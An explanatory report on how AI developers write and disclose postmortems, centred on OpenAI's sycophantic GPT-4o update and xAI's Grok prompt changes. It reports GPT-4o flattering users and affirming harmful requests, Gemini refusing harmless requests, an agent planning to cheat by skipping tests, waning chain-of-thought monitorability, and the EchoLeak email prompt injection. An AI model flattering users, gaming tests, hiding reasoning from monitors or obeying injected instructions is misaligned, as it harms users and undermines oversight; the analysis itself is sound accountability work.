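# Developer postmortems and voluntary disclosure of AI model failures

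## What a developer postmortem is and how to judge one

A developer postmortem is an AI company's written account of how its model failed, why it failed, and what the company will change. Some of these accounts stay inside the company, and some go only to a regulator. The public usually reads them as posts on the company's website. OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which made ChatGPT flatter its users, is one of the best known. xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts, the standing instructions given to the chatbot, is a related kind of disclosure.

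A company that publishes a postmortem is reporting on itself. It built the model, employs whoever made the mistake, holds nearly all the evidence, and may lose customers or a lawsuit by being candid. Any postmortem should therefore be judged on how much readers learn from it and what reason they have to believe it.

### The outage report and its rules

The postmortem comes from software engineering, where companies write up their outages. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's guidance on running large systems, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, the steps engineers took to resolve it, its root causes and the follow-up work. Google's teams decide in advance which events call for one, such as downtime beyond a set threshold, any loss of data, or a monitoring failure, which usually means that a person found the problem before an alarm went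 off. *Software Engineering at Google* (2017) gives the usual headings: summary, impact, timeline, root causes, what worked and what didn't, and action items. The impact section gives figures where possible, such as the length of the outage and the queries and revenue lost. Senior engineers then review the draft and check, among other things, whether the root cause analysis goes deep enough.

Engineers call a good postmortem "blameless", and Google traces the practice to healthcare and avionics. John Allspaw, then at the online marketplace Etsy, explained the reasoning in a text that Etsy (2016) dates to 2012 and that he reposted on Kitchen Soap as *Learning from Failure at Etsy*. Engineers who expect punishment leave out details, so managers know less about how people really do the work, the conditions behind the failure stay in place, and the failure recurs. Etsy therefore let engineers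 recount what they did, saw, expected and assumed without fear of reprisal. Allspaw wanted what he called the second story, which treats an error as a symptom of deeper weaknesses in the organisation instead of stopping at the error, as the first story does.

The argument for blameless postmortems is about candour inside a firm, and it applies less well to publication. Etsy can promise an engineer that she will keep her job, but nobody can assure Etsy that its customers and competitors will be as forgiving. An account that names no decision-maker may also conceal that somebody overruled a warning.

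Published outage reports can still be very good. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, from Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, explains a failure that began at 11:48 p.m. on 19 October 2025 and ended at 2:20 p.m. the next day. Several copies of one program kept a database service's address records up to date. One copy, running unusually late, overwrote a new set of records with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old set during cleanup, which left the service with no address. Engineers had found the fault by 12:38 a.m. and restored the records by 2:25 a.m. AWS turned the automation off worldwide and said it would fix the flaw before turning it back on.

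AWS also commits to publishing a summary of any event with "broad and significant customer impact", and has listed eighteen since April 2011. A standing promise like this limits the company's freedom to choose which failures to discuss, but AWS keeps some discretion because it sets no numerical threshold for "significant".

Most public reports are less detailed. Sillito and Kutomi (2020), in *Failures and Fixes*, went through 584 of them to find fifteen recent ones with enough detail to study. The typical report gave the cause and the fix but left out how the company detected and investigated the problem. Sillito and Kutomi think this is because companies often write reports to reassure users that the trouble is over. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a larger collection, fits the pattern at least on causes and fixes, with 911 root causes and 832 remedies drawn from 950 public reports on five cloud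 systems. A reader who doesn't know how the company detected a problem cannot tell whether its monitoring works. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

The postmortem format also fits some AI failures badly. An outage starts and stops at a known minute, but a chatbot that flatters people or slightly encourages their delusions may do so for months in conversations that look harmless one by one. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, call such harms "standing conditions", which are continuous and spread thinly over many people, with no single event to isolate. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison praised OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o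 update, comparing it to "a good outage postmortem", and then remarked that this incident was a personality bug. The timeline and impact are much harder to write for that kind of bug.

### Where a model goes wrong

A language model first learns from a huge body of general text, then goes through post-training, which shapes how it behaves. According to an OpenAI description quoted by Willison, the company trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make highly scored kinds of answer more likely. These scores are a reward signal, and if they favour the wrong behaviour, the model learns it. For example, users may give better marks to answers that agree with them than to correct answers, and a model trained on those marks drifts towards flattery. Before a full release, the developer may run an A/B test, in which it gives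 some users the new version, leaves others on the old one, and compares how the two groups respond.

The system prompt is text that the developer places before the user's message each time the model answers. Changing it requires no training, so a fault caused by the prompt can appear and disappear within hours. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives a mild example from September 2024, when Anthropic added an instruction that its model Claude should not dismiss news from after its training period as unverified or rumour, presumably because such dismissals had been confusing people.

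A failure can also come from the serving software, the code that runs the model and carries text between it, the user and any tools. Faults in this software can look like a lack of ability in the model. For example, a coding assistant may leave a bug in place because the software passed it only part of the error messages.

Finally, the model may be working as an agent, which uses tools such as a web browser or a command line to carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Developers test agents in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment that should keep an agent's actions from reaching anything outside. An agent can do damage even when every component is working, by misreading its task or pursuing it in a way nobody wanted.

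Each of these failures leaves different evidence behind. The middle column below follows the records that Ezell and colleagues want developers to keep.

| Where the fault lies | What the company can consult | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Change logs, training data, reward signals, test results | Changed behaviour |
| System prompt | The wording of each version and the time of each change | Changed behaviour, and the text if the company publishes it |
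| Serving software | Logs of what each component received and sent on | Errors, with no sign of their origin |
| An agent's own actions | Logs of every input, tool call and output; the chain of thought | Effects on other people's systems, and those people's own logs |

The chain of thought is the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers or acts. Investigators value it, with some reason. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat by skipping tests of its code. But Ezell and colleagues point out that the written reasoning does not always match what produced the action, and that a developer who penalises a model in training for thinking about cheating may get a model that cheats without writing those thoughts down. The evidence may also be getting worse. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026)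 mentions reports of a notable decline in how well OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can be monitored through its chain of thought.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's office assistant 365 Copilot that researchers reported to the company, shows how little an outsider can do without these records. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made the assistant leak private data. Ezell and colleagues could reconstruct the attack from the public advisories. But they could not determine whether the model had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from a user's request or had distinguished them and complied anyway, and these two failures need different fixes. The records are also temporary. In 2025 Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default, and stored nothing under its agreements with some business customers. A company that starts its inquiry late may therefore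 be telling the truth when it says it doesn't know what caused a failure.

### Who makes the company talk, and to whom

Disclosure is voluntary when a company publishes information without a legal duty to do so, and mandated when a law requires it to tell a regulator, investors or the public. Many cases fit neither description well, because somebody else found the failure and the company is explaining what people already know. The company can hardly stay silent, even though no law requires it to speak. This can be called forced disclosure.

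The distinction affects what a reader can infer. A company that discloses a failure unprompted chose it from all those it knows of, and the reader doesn't know how many others there are. A company answering a newspaper did not choose the failure and controls only the explanation. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses Gomez and colleagues' term "detection asymmetry" for the underlying problem, which is that developers both see safety problems and decide whether to disclose them. The same survey found no instrument with a binding duty to report a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not, so the public in those jurisdictions learns of a near miss only if the developer chooses to disclose it or someone leaks it.

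The audience for a report also matters. California's SB 53, for instance, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services rather than to the people who use the model. A regulator can receive material that would expose users or trade secrets if a company posted it online. For this reason, *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) proposes varying the detail of a report depending on whether it is for the public, for researchers who must reproduce the failure, or for a court. It also proposes limiting standardised reports to broad categories with no narrative text. This format would protect privacy and make incidents easy to count, but it would leave out the account of how one thing led to another, which is what makes a postmortem useful.

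### Completeness and credibility

A complete account covers seven points:

1. the event itself, meaning what the model did;
2. its extent, in answers, users or systems;
3. the timeline, including when the company noticed and when it told anyone;
4. the cause;
5. who was affected;
6. what the company knew beforehand;
7. what will change.

Of these, prior knowledge is probably the most damaging for a developer to disclose, since it can show that an apparent accident resulted from a decision. The people affected may be the hardest to identify, even for a developer acting in good faith. Gomez and colleagues observe that a developer may watch its model give dangerous help and never learn what the user did with it. A postmortem is more complete if it admits such a gap.

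An account's level of detail doesn't determine whether it is true, so credibility has to be judged separately. Four things can make an account more credible. First, it may embarrass the company. Companies seldom make up embarrassing faults, though they may admit a small one to draw attention from a larger one. Second, outsiders may be able to check the account. Detail helps here because other people could contradict each exact time or named version. Third, someone outside the company may have had access to the evidence. Fourth, the company may face legal penalties for a false statement. Without any of these, readers have only the company's reputation to go on.

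Microsoft put Tay, an experimental chatbot, on Twitter on Wednesday 23 March 2016. Within hours it was repeating racially and politically charged messages, and then producing its own. The next day, a spokesperson blamed "a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, apologised for the "unintended offensive and hurtful tweets", as Vanian (2016) reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*.

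Microsoft was forced to disclose this failure, and did so quickly. The tweets were public, so nobody had to trust Microsoft about what happened. Some users may well have set out to corrupt the bot, but that is half an explanation at best. Only Microsoft could find out why strangers' messages could steer what Tay wrote, and whether anyone at the company had tried the same thing before launch. The Thursday statement addressed neither question and put the fault entirely outside the company. In Allspaw's terms it was a first story, with the users in the role of the careless engineer. Lee's apology a day later went further against Microsoft's interests, so it deserves more belief, at least as an admission that the company bore some responsibility.

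Google's case came eight years later. Its Gemini app had begun to generate pictures of people, and in February 2024 users shared examples of it giving historical figures the wrong race. Morris (2024), *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, reported that Google paused the feature on Thursday 22 February, when critics such as Elon Musk were already calling the company "woke". Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, gave Google's explanation on the Friday. *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'*, from Fox Business, also reports the pause and then the explanation.

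Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, described the event frankly and called the images "embarrassing and wrong". He gave two causes. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Second, the model had over time become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. This is a better explanation than Microsoft's Thursday statement because it places the fault in Google's own work and accounts for both kinds of complaint. But Raghavan didn't specify whether "tuning" meant post-training, a hidden instruction added to each request, or something else. He said only that "some" images were inaccurate or offensive. He mentioned the launch three weeks earlier and the recent pause, but not when Google first noticed the problem. He also didn't say what tests Google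 had run before launch or what the results were. The feature would stay off until Google had improved it, after "extensive testing" that he didn't describe.

The post does only moderately well on the four supports. The admission was somewhat embarrassing for Google, and the pause left it temporarily without a product. Users could compare the post's description of the images with the images themselves. But Raghavan mentioned no outside examination of the tuning, and he published no record that anyone could use to test the two causes he gave. Readers could confirm that the images were bad and that Google had switched the feature off, but they had to take Raghavan's word for what had gone wrong in between.

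## OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's explanation of its GPT-4o update goes much further than Google's explanation of Gemini's pictures, although OpenAI needed two attempts. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model in the spring of 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users or agreed with them at the expense of accuracy or their own interests.

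### The event

Most of the dates come from *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the second and longer of OpenAI's two posts. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described the new version as more proactive and "better at guiding conversations toward productive outcomes".

Users soon reported sycophantic responses. One said on Reddit that ChatGPT had called his joke business, selling excrement on a stick, a work of genius and had encouraged him to put $30,000 into it. When another complained to the model that it had become sycophantic, it congratulated him on his self-awareness. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes a more serious case, in which ChatGPT provided affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness to someone who had asked for them while pretending to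 have an eating disorder.

OpenAI's staff watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday 27 April they could see that the model was not working as it should. Late that night they changed its system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on Tuesday that free users had the old version back and that paying users would get it later in the day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

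The new system prompt was a temporary fix. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, explained that an instruction can't remove sycophancy that a model learned in training, because it is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

### The first post and its critics

OpenAI published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on Tuesday 29 April. In it, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The post offered almost no other diagnosis. Willison (2025) called it "relatively thin", though he thought it remarkable that OpenAI had put anything about the problem on its news site. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, called the explanation "paper thin" and thought it added little to what people already knew.

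Before the post appeared, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, had made a more specific complaint. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave and includes a section against sycophancy. Adler found it concerning that OpenAI had released a model "that so clearly has different goals than they want for it", as quoted in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025). OpenAI's first post mentioned the Spec as the starting point for its training, but didn't explain how a model that violated it had passed review.

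The short post also did not correct a mistaken theory about the cause. When announcing the first fix, OpenAI employee Aidan McLaughlin had written that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". Outsiders then extracted the old and new system prompts from ChatGPT and compared them. The old one told the model to "match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". This change seemed to explain the problem, and on 30 April Willison decided to believe it did in the absence of a denial. In an update to *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, Willison (2025) noted that OpenAI had later told people the "vibe" phrase was not the cause. Other observers said the phrase had been in the prompt for much longer. Within a week, OpenAI or its staff had pointed first to the system message, then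 to short-term feedback, and finally to several training changes acting together.

The second post came out on Friday 2 May. The table compares the two on the seven points of a complete account.

| | Post of 29 April | Post of 2 May |
|---|---|---|
| What the model did | Gave answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous" | Also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions |
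| Extent | ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, mentioned only to explain why one personality can't suit everyone | No figure |
| Timeline | An update "last week", since withdrawn | Dates for the rollout, the new system prompt and the rollback |
| Cause | Too much attention to short-term feedback | Several changes that together weakened the main reward signal |
| People affected | Possible discomfort and distress | Possible harm to mental health and over-reliance, with no cases or numbers |
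| Prior knowledge | Nothing | Testers' doubts, earlier discussions of sycophancy, and the lack of any test for it |
| What will change | Training methods and system prompts, use of feedback, wider user testing, more evaluations, a choice of personalities | Power to block a launch over behaviour, opt-in early testing, more weight on hands-on testing, better evaluations, fuller announcements |

The second post explains the cause of the failure and what OpenAI knew beforehand much better than the first, but its remedies are narrower in one respect. In April, OpenAI promised to revise how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction gets more weight. In May, it identified users' feedback as a likely contributor to the failure, but every item on its new list of improvements concerned testing, approval or communication. Mowshowitz looked for a commitment to stop using thumbs-up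 and thumbs-down data as a reward and didn't find one.

### The stated cause

OpenAI's engineers test many small adjustments to post-training separately, then combine the promising ones into a single model. The April update combined changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and more recent data.

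One of these changes added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath each answer. This was a sensible addition, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But the model's answers are scored by a combination of signals, so giving a new one influence reduces the influence of the others. OpenAI believed that its primary signal had been "holding sycophancy in check" and that the changes together had weakened it. Users also tend to reward agreeable answers, so the new signal probably pushed the model toward sycophancy as well as diluting the primary signal. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

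Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and the model can answer candidly or flatter the user. In this invented example, the candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, while the flattering answer scores 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.9 on user feedback.

- If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and feedback a weight of 0, the candid answer wins by 0.8 to 0.6.
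- If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the candid answer gets 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64, and the flattering answer gets 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.72. The flattering answer wins.

Over many such comparisons, the second model learns to flatter, even though the answers have not changed and the primary signal still rewards candour as much as before.

The result depends heavily on the weights. With these scores, the two answers tie when feedback has a weight of 2/7, or about 0.29. At a weight of 0.2, the candid answer still wins by 0.72 to 0.66, so engineers who tested that change alone would see nothing wrong. Suppose a second change, also invented, makes flattery more convincing and raises the flattering answer's primary score from 0.6 to 0.7. This change is also harmless by itself, because the candid answer still wins by 0.8 to 0.7. With both changes, however, the flattering answer wins, scoring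 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.74 against 0.72 for the candid one. OpenAI described this kind of interaction, in which changes that seem harmless separately cause a failure when combined.

Outside specialists found the explanation plausible. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict whether users would click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and had then used its predictions as rewards. A standard reward model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, whereas a click rates a single answer. Lambert thought this signal had proved too easy to exploit, since a model trained on several rewards will optimize for the simplest. He also quoted the researcher John Schulman, who suspected that sycophancy arises when the same person writes the question and judges the answer, as is always the case with thumbs-up data.

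Outsiders can judge whether OpenAI's explanation is plausible, but they can't confirm it. OpenAI called it an "early assessment" and hedged it with "may have" and "we believe". The direct test would be to retrain the model without the new signal and see whether the flattery disappeared, but OpenAI reported no such test.

### The review that missed it

Before launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of the update, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. It also ran safety evaluations and had experienced staff talk to the model at length, which the company calls a "vibe check". It then ran an A/B test on a small number of users.

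The offline evaluations generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, even though the Model Spec discouraged it and staff had been discussing the risk "for a while". OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work wasn't part of the approval process. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly concerned harm done by malicious users, whereas sycophancy harms users who have no bad intentions. OpenAI also had some tests for deception and hallucination, but used them mainly to track overall progress.

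The A/B test was also positive. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which of two answers users prefer, and how much they use the product. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, so the test had the same weakness as the training and was very unlikely to expose it.

According to OpenAI, none of the human testers explicitly reported sycophancy, but some were concerned about the model's changed tone and style, and some thought it "felt" slightly off. The company then had to decide whether to hold back an update with good metrics because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, and a week later said this was "the wrong call".

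Lambert had some sympathy with the decision. He estimated that a developer checks perhaps hundreds of signals before a release, and noted that researchers are trained to trust what they can measure. Models often seem odd in ways that are hard to describe exactly. This is a fair defence of the people who discounted a vague complaint, but a weaker one of the company, because none of the metrics they trusted measured sycophancy. Mowshowitz argued that the expert testers should have had something close to a veto, because the company isn't ready to launch a model if they think it is off and nobody knows why.

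The best reason to believe the second post is that OpenAI admits in it to overruling its testers. OpenAI disclosed that somebody had noticed a problem and that managers had gone ahead anyway, which makes the release look more like a choice than an accident. If it had said only that its tests missed a subtle fault, readers would have had no way to know otherwise. Reporters quickly focused on this admission. Franzen (2025), in *OpenAI overrode concerns of expert testers to release sycophantic GPT-4o*, asked why the company had expert testers at all if it gave their views less weight than the crowd's. OpenAI may still have chosen the mildest true version of what happened.

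### What OpenAI left out

The second post contains no measurements. It doesn't give the weights of the reward signals or how much they had changed, so readers can't tell whether the thumbs data made up a tiny or a large share of the total, a difference that decided the outcome in the invented example. It also omits how many people were in the A/B test, how long the test ran, how large their preference was, and the evaluation scores for the faulty version and its replacement. It doesn't name the decision-maker, which is normal in a blameless postmortem, but it doesn't give that person's role either, so readers can't tell whether safety staff had a say.

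OpenAI's post on the April update gives just as little detail about harm. The company recognised that the model might have encouraged risky behaviour or worsened people's mental state, but it reported no attempt to find out whether this had happened. Checking would have been difficult but perhaps possible. Later in 2025, after launching GPT-5, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% showed unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT.

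John Pressman, a commentator quoted by Mowshowitz, complained that readers still couldn't tell a minor deployment mistake from a "five alarm fire". Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had given enough information to judge the launch decision, which he judged harshly, but agreed that the origin of the flattery was much less clear. The post is strong on one of the four supports for credibility, embarrassment, and weak on the other three. OpenAI withdrew the model within days, mentioned no outside investigator, and published almost nothing that another researcher could test.

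### What reporters found later

In November 2025 the *New York Times* published an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some speaking with the company's approval and others anonymously. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), as the article was titled by an outlet that republished it, confirms the outline of OpenAI's account. Staff had prepared many candidate versions, and the one that did best in A/B testing was known internally as HH. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was off, but the company launched it because of its test results. When employees examined the failure, they concluded that they had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

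These sources had worked at OpenAI, so their confirmation isn't fully independent. But the anonymous ones had no obvious reason to defend the company's account, and they made it look incomplete on several points.

First, the testers' doubts seem to have been more definite than OpenAI suggested. Its post described concerns about tone and style and a feeling that something was off. Three employees told the *Times* that the tone team had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging service, to discuss the model's sycophancy, which according to the reporters happened before the launch. Both accounts could be literally true, since OpenAI wrote only that nobody had "explicitly flagged" sycophancy as part of hands-on testing, and a Slack discussion may not have counted. But the post gives the impression that the testers had failed to identify the problem, when at least some of them had apparently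 recognized it as sycophancy.

Second, OpenAI was vague about which results had led it to release the update. It referred to "positive signals" from users who had tried the model. Four employees told the *Times* that people in the test preferred HH's answers and were also more likely to come back to ChatGPT every day. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update when this return rate had become an important measure. OpenAI had disclosed that its A/B tests measure "usage patterns", but it didn't mention that a gain in daily use had counted in the update's favour.

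This bears on whether the flattery was deliberate. Lambert reported that many respected people he knew believed it was. He disagreed because staff who train model behaviour at the leading companies had told him they weren't concerned with keeping users engaged. The *Times* account is compatible with his view. Trainers may have had no interest in retention while the people choosing among finished versions did, and choosing for retention favours flattery even if nobody intends it.

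The third gap is that OpenAI told users in both posts that they now had an earlier version with more balanced behaviour, but didn't say which one. According to the *Times*, the company went back to a version from late March, known as GG, because it didn't want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG was sycophantic too, and Altman had said as much in public at the time. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* quotes him as writing that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality too sycophantic.

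The Batch says OpenAI went back to a different version, from November 2024. The *Times* is more likely to be right, since its reporters had sources inside the company and OpenAI's release notes support its account. The notes say OpenAI reverted "the most recent update", and they date the previous GPT-4o update to 27 March. If the *Times* is right, the post of 2 May described a problem that began on 24 April and ended within a week, but hundreds of millions of people went on using a model with a milder form of it. Adler had asked in May, in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now*, whether the fix had worked.

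The company had also received warnings before the update. In March, Altman and other executives began getting strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the *Times* that these messages had put the behaviour "on our radar". OpenAI mentioned none of this in either post, although the emails, like the testers' doubts, were part of what it knew before the update. At that time the company wasn't searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, so it had little idea how common such cases were.

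The *Times* found nearly 50 people who had suffered mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These crises should not be attributed to the April update, which lasted only a few days. Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, began discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March and died in April, so most or all of his conversations took place with earlier versions. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, and seven other parties filed suits in November, according to PolitiFact. The claims, which include wrongful death and negligence, are allegations that OpenAI can contest. The first suit prompted OpenAI to acknowledge that ChatGPT's safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, a limitation that neither post had mentioned.

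### What became of the promises

In April 2025 OpenAI promised to let users choose among several default personalities, and it did. It added a few that year, including Cynic, Robot and Listener. In November it revised them and added three more, according to SD Times' *OpenAI's latest update delivers GPT-5.1 models and capabilities*. OpenAI had also talked of using "democratic feedback" to shape ChatGPT's behaviour, and its notes for September 2025 mention changes to the Spec that drew on public input.

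OpenAI has a mixed record of keeping its promises about announcements. On 2 May it conceded that it had not "proactively" announced the April update because it expected the changes to be subtle. Altman had announced the update on X, saying that it "improved both intelligence and personality", but this gave users very little information. OpenAI promised to announce all future model updates, subtle or not, and to explain the known limitations of each.

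OpenAI had promised users "the good and the bad", and its *Model Release Notes* started well. On 12 May 2025 OpenAI recorded a small change to GPT-4o's system instructions that affected only when the model used its image tool. The notes for 7 June, on an upgrade to ChatGPT's voice, have a section on known limitations, which warns of odd changes in pitch and sounds resembling advertisements or background music. The notes for a model called o3-pro, three days later, also list limitations. After that the practice stopped, at least in this document, which has no other section with that heading up to August 2026. Some later entries describe changes of style quite precisely. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI reported that it was reducing "teaser-style phrasing" and gave examples. This is far better than an entry from August 2024, in which the company joked about "bug fixes" and admitted that it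 didn't know how to describe the changes. But the later entries mostly describe what has improved.

The release notes also omit the launches of two default models. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025) describes GPT-5.1 Instant, launched in November 2025, as warmer than its predecessor. Added warmth was the kind of change that had gone wrong in April, yet the model first appears in the notes in March 2026, when OpenAI withdrew it. The notes also have no entry for the launch of GPT-5.5 Instant, which became the default on 5 May 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). OpenAI announced both models elsewhere, so it wasn't hiding them, but the notes alone give an incomplete history of ChatGPT's behaviour.

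A less visible change is more troubling. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spent on a problem at two of its settings, because users seemed to prefer faster answers. By mistake it also shortened a third setting, intended for people who wanted longer reasoning. The notes have no entry for that date, and OpenAI disclosed both the change and the mistake only on 4 February, when it restored the third setting. The disclosure lag was 25 days. The explanation was frank, but OpenAI had promised to announce this sort of change, and people paying for longer reasoning got less of it for more than three weeks.

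OpenAI's most important promise, and the hardest to verify, was to treat personality, deception and similar problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. Its release notes can't show how often it has done so, because they list only models that were released. They do record a related case from 6 June 2025, when OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. Its automated monitoring had detected a rise in "content flags". This suggests that OpenAI was watching its models more closely after launch, but it also means that the review before launch had let a faulty version through. In its one-sentence entry, OpenAI didn't explain why that happened or what kind of content had set off the flags.

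Outsiders can also test the models, and this evidence is more favourable. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less likely to validate users and more likely to challenge delusions. The advocacy group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab also found a marked improvement in simulated crises. These results support OpenAI's claim to have taken the problem seriously, but they can't show whether a reviewer with doubts can now stop a launch.

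Such a reviewer would still be under pressure. In October 2025 Turley declared a "Code Orange" at OpenAI and told employees that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, according to four people with access to the company's Slack. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising the number of daily users by 5% before the end of the year. Daily use was also one of the measures on which HH had beaten the other candidates in April. OpenAI released the warmer GPT-5.1 Instant the following month, in November. The *Times* reported no connection between the target and that model, and a warmer chatbot need not be sycophantic.

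## xAI's publication of Grok's system prompts

OpenAI's sycophantic model went wrong in training, so outsiders could judge only whether the company's explanation was plausible. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, traced most of the 2025 failures of its chatbot Grok to the system prompt. Because a system prompt is ordinary text that anyone can read, xAI could publish the prompt along with its explanation, and in May 2025 it promised to do so.

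### Two unauthorized changes

In February 2025, users of X, which Musk also owns, found a new instruction in Grok's system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. According to Fortune (2025), he said that an employee had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". eWeek reported that he also said code reviewers had missed the change and Musk had played no part in it. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out.

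Users could catch it because xAI let them see the prompt. Babuschkin wrote that it was company policy not to protect its prompts, because people should be able to see what xAI asks of Grok. The Decoder (2025) reported, however, that the prompt included an instruction not to display it, which Babuschkin explained as a precaution against Grok accidentally including it in answers.

The second change did more damage. On Wednesday 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide", a far-right conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa. One person who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply on the subject, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Another had asked it to confirm a baseball player's salary. The replies stopped within a few hours, and many were deleted. Platformer's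 *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* adds that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before posting an explanation late on Thursday.

In that statement, quoted by Gizmodo, xAI wrote that at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May "an unauthorized modification was made" to the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to people on X. The change had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", against the company's policies and values. xAI said it had investigated thoroughly, and it made three promises:

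- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and track changes to it. The public could then "give feedback to every prompt change that we make to Grok", in the words of the statement as IT-Online printed it.
- It would tighten its review process so that no employee could change the prompt alone.
- It would set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond faster to bad answers.

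xAI disclosed little of what its investigation had found. It gave the time of the change almost to the minute, but not the name or role of the person who made it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* noted that xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, either. Nor did it explain how somebody had bypassed review, although reviewers had already missed a change in February and readers would want to know whether the same weakness was to blame. It also left out the words of the inserted instruction. Because xAI restored the old prompt before it began publishing, readers could see the repaired text but not the text that had caused the trouble.

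The only version of that instruction comes from Grok itself. *Make The Prompt Public*, an essay by the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, quotes it at length. Grok was to accept the claim of white genocide as real, reflect this view in its answers "even if the query is unrelated", and remain sceptical of "mainstream narratives" that dismissed the claim. Such an instruction would explain the behaviour very well, but that isn't strong evidence that the quoted text is genuine, because a model asked why it keeps mentioning South Africa may well invent an instruction that fits. The AI Futures Project warned that this one could be a hallucination. It also mentioned a theory that the command had entered through some peripheral tool, in which case publishing the prompt would not address the problem.

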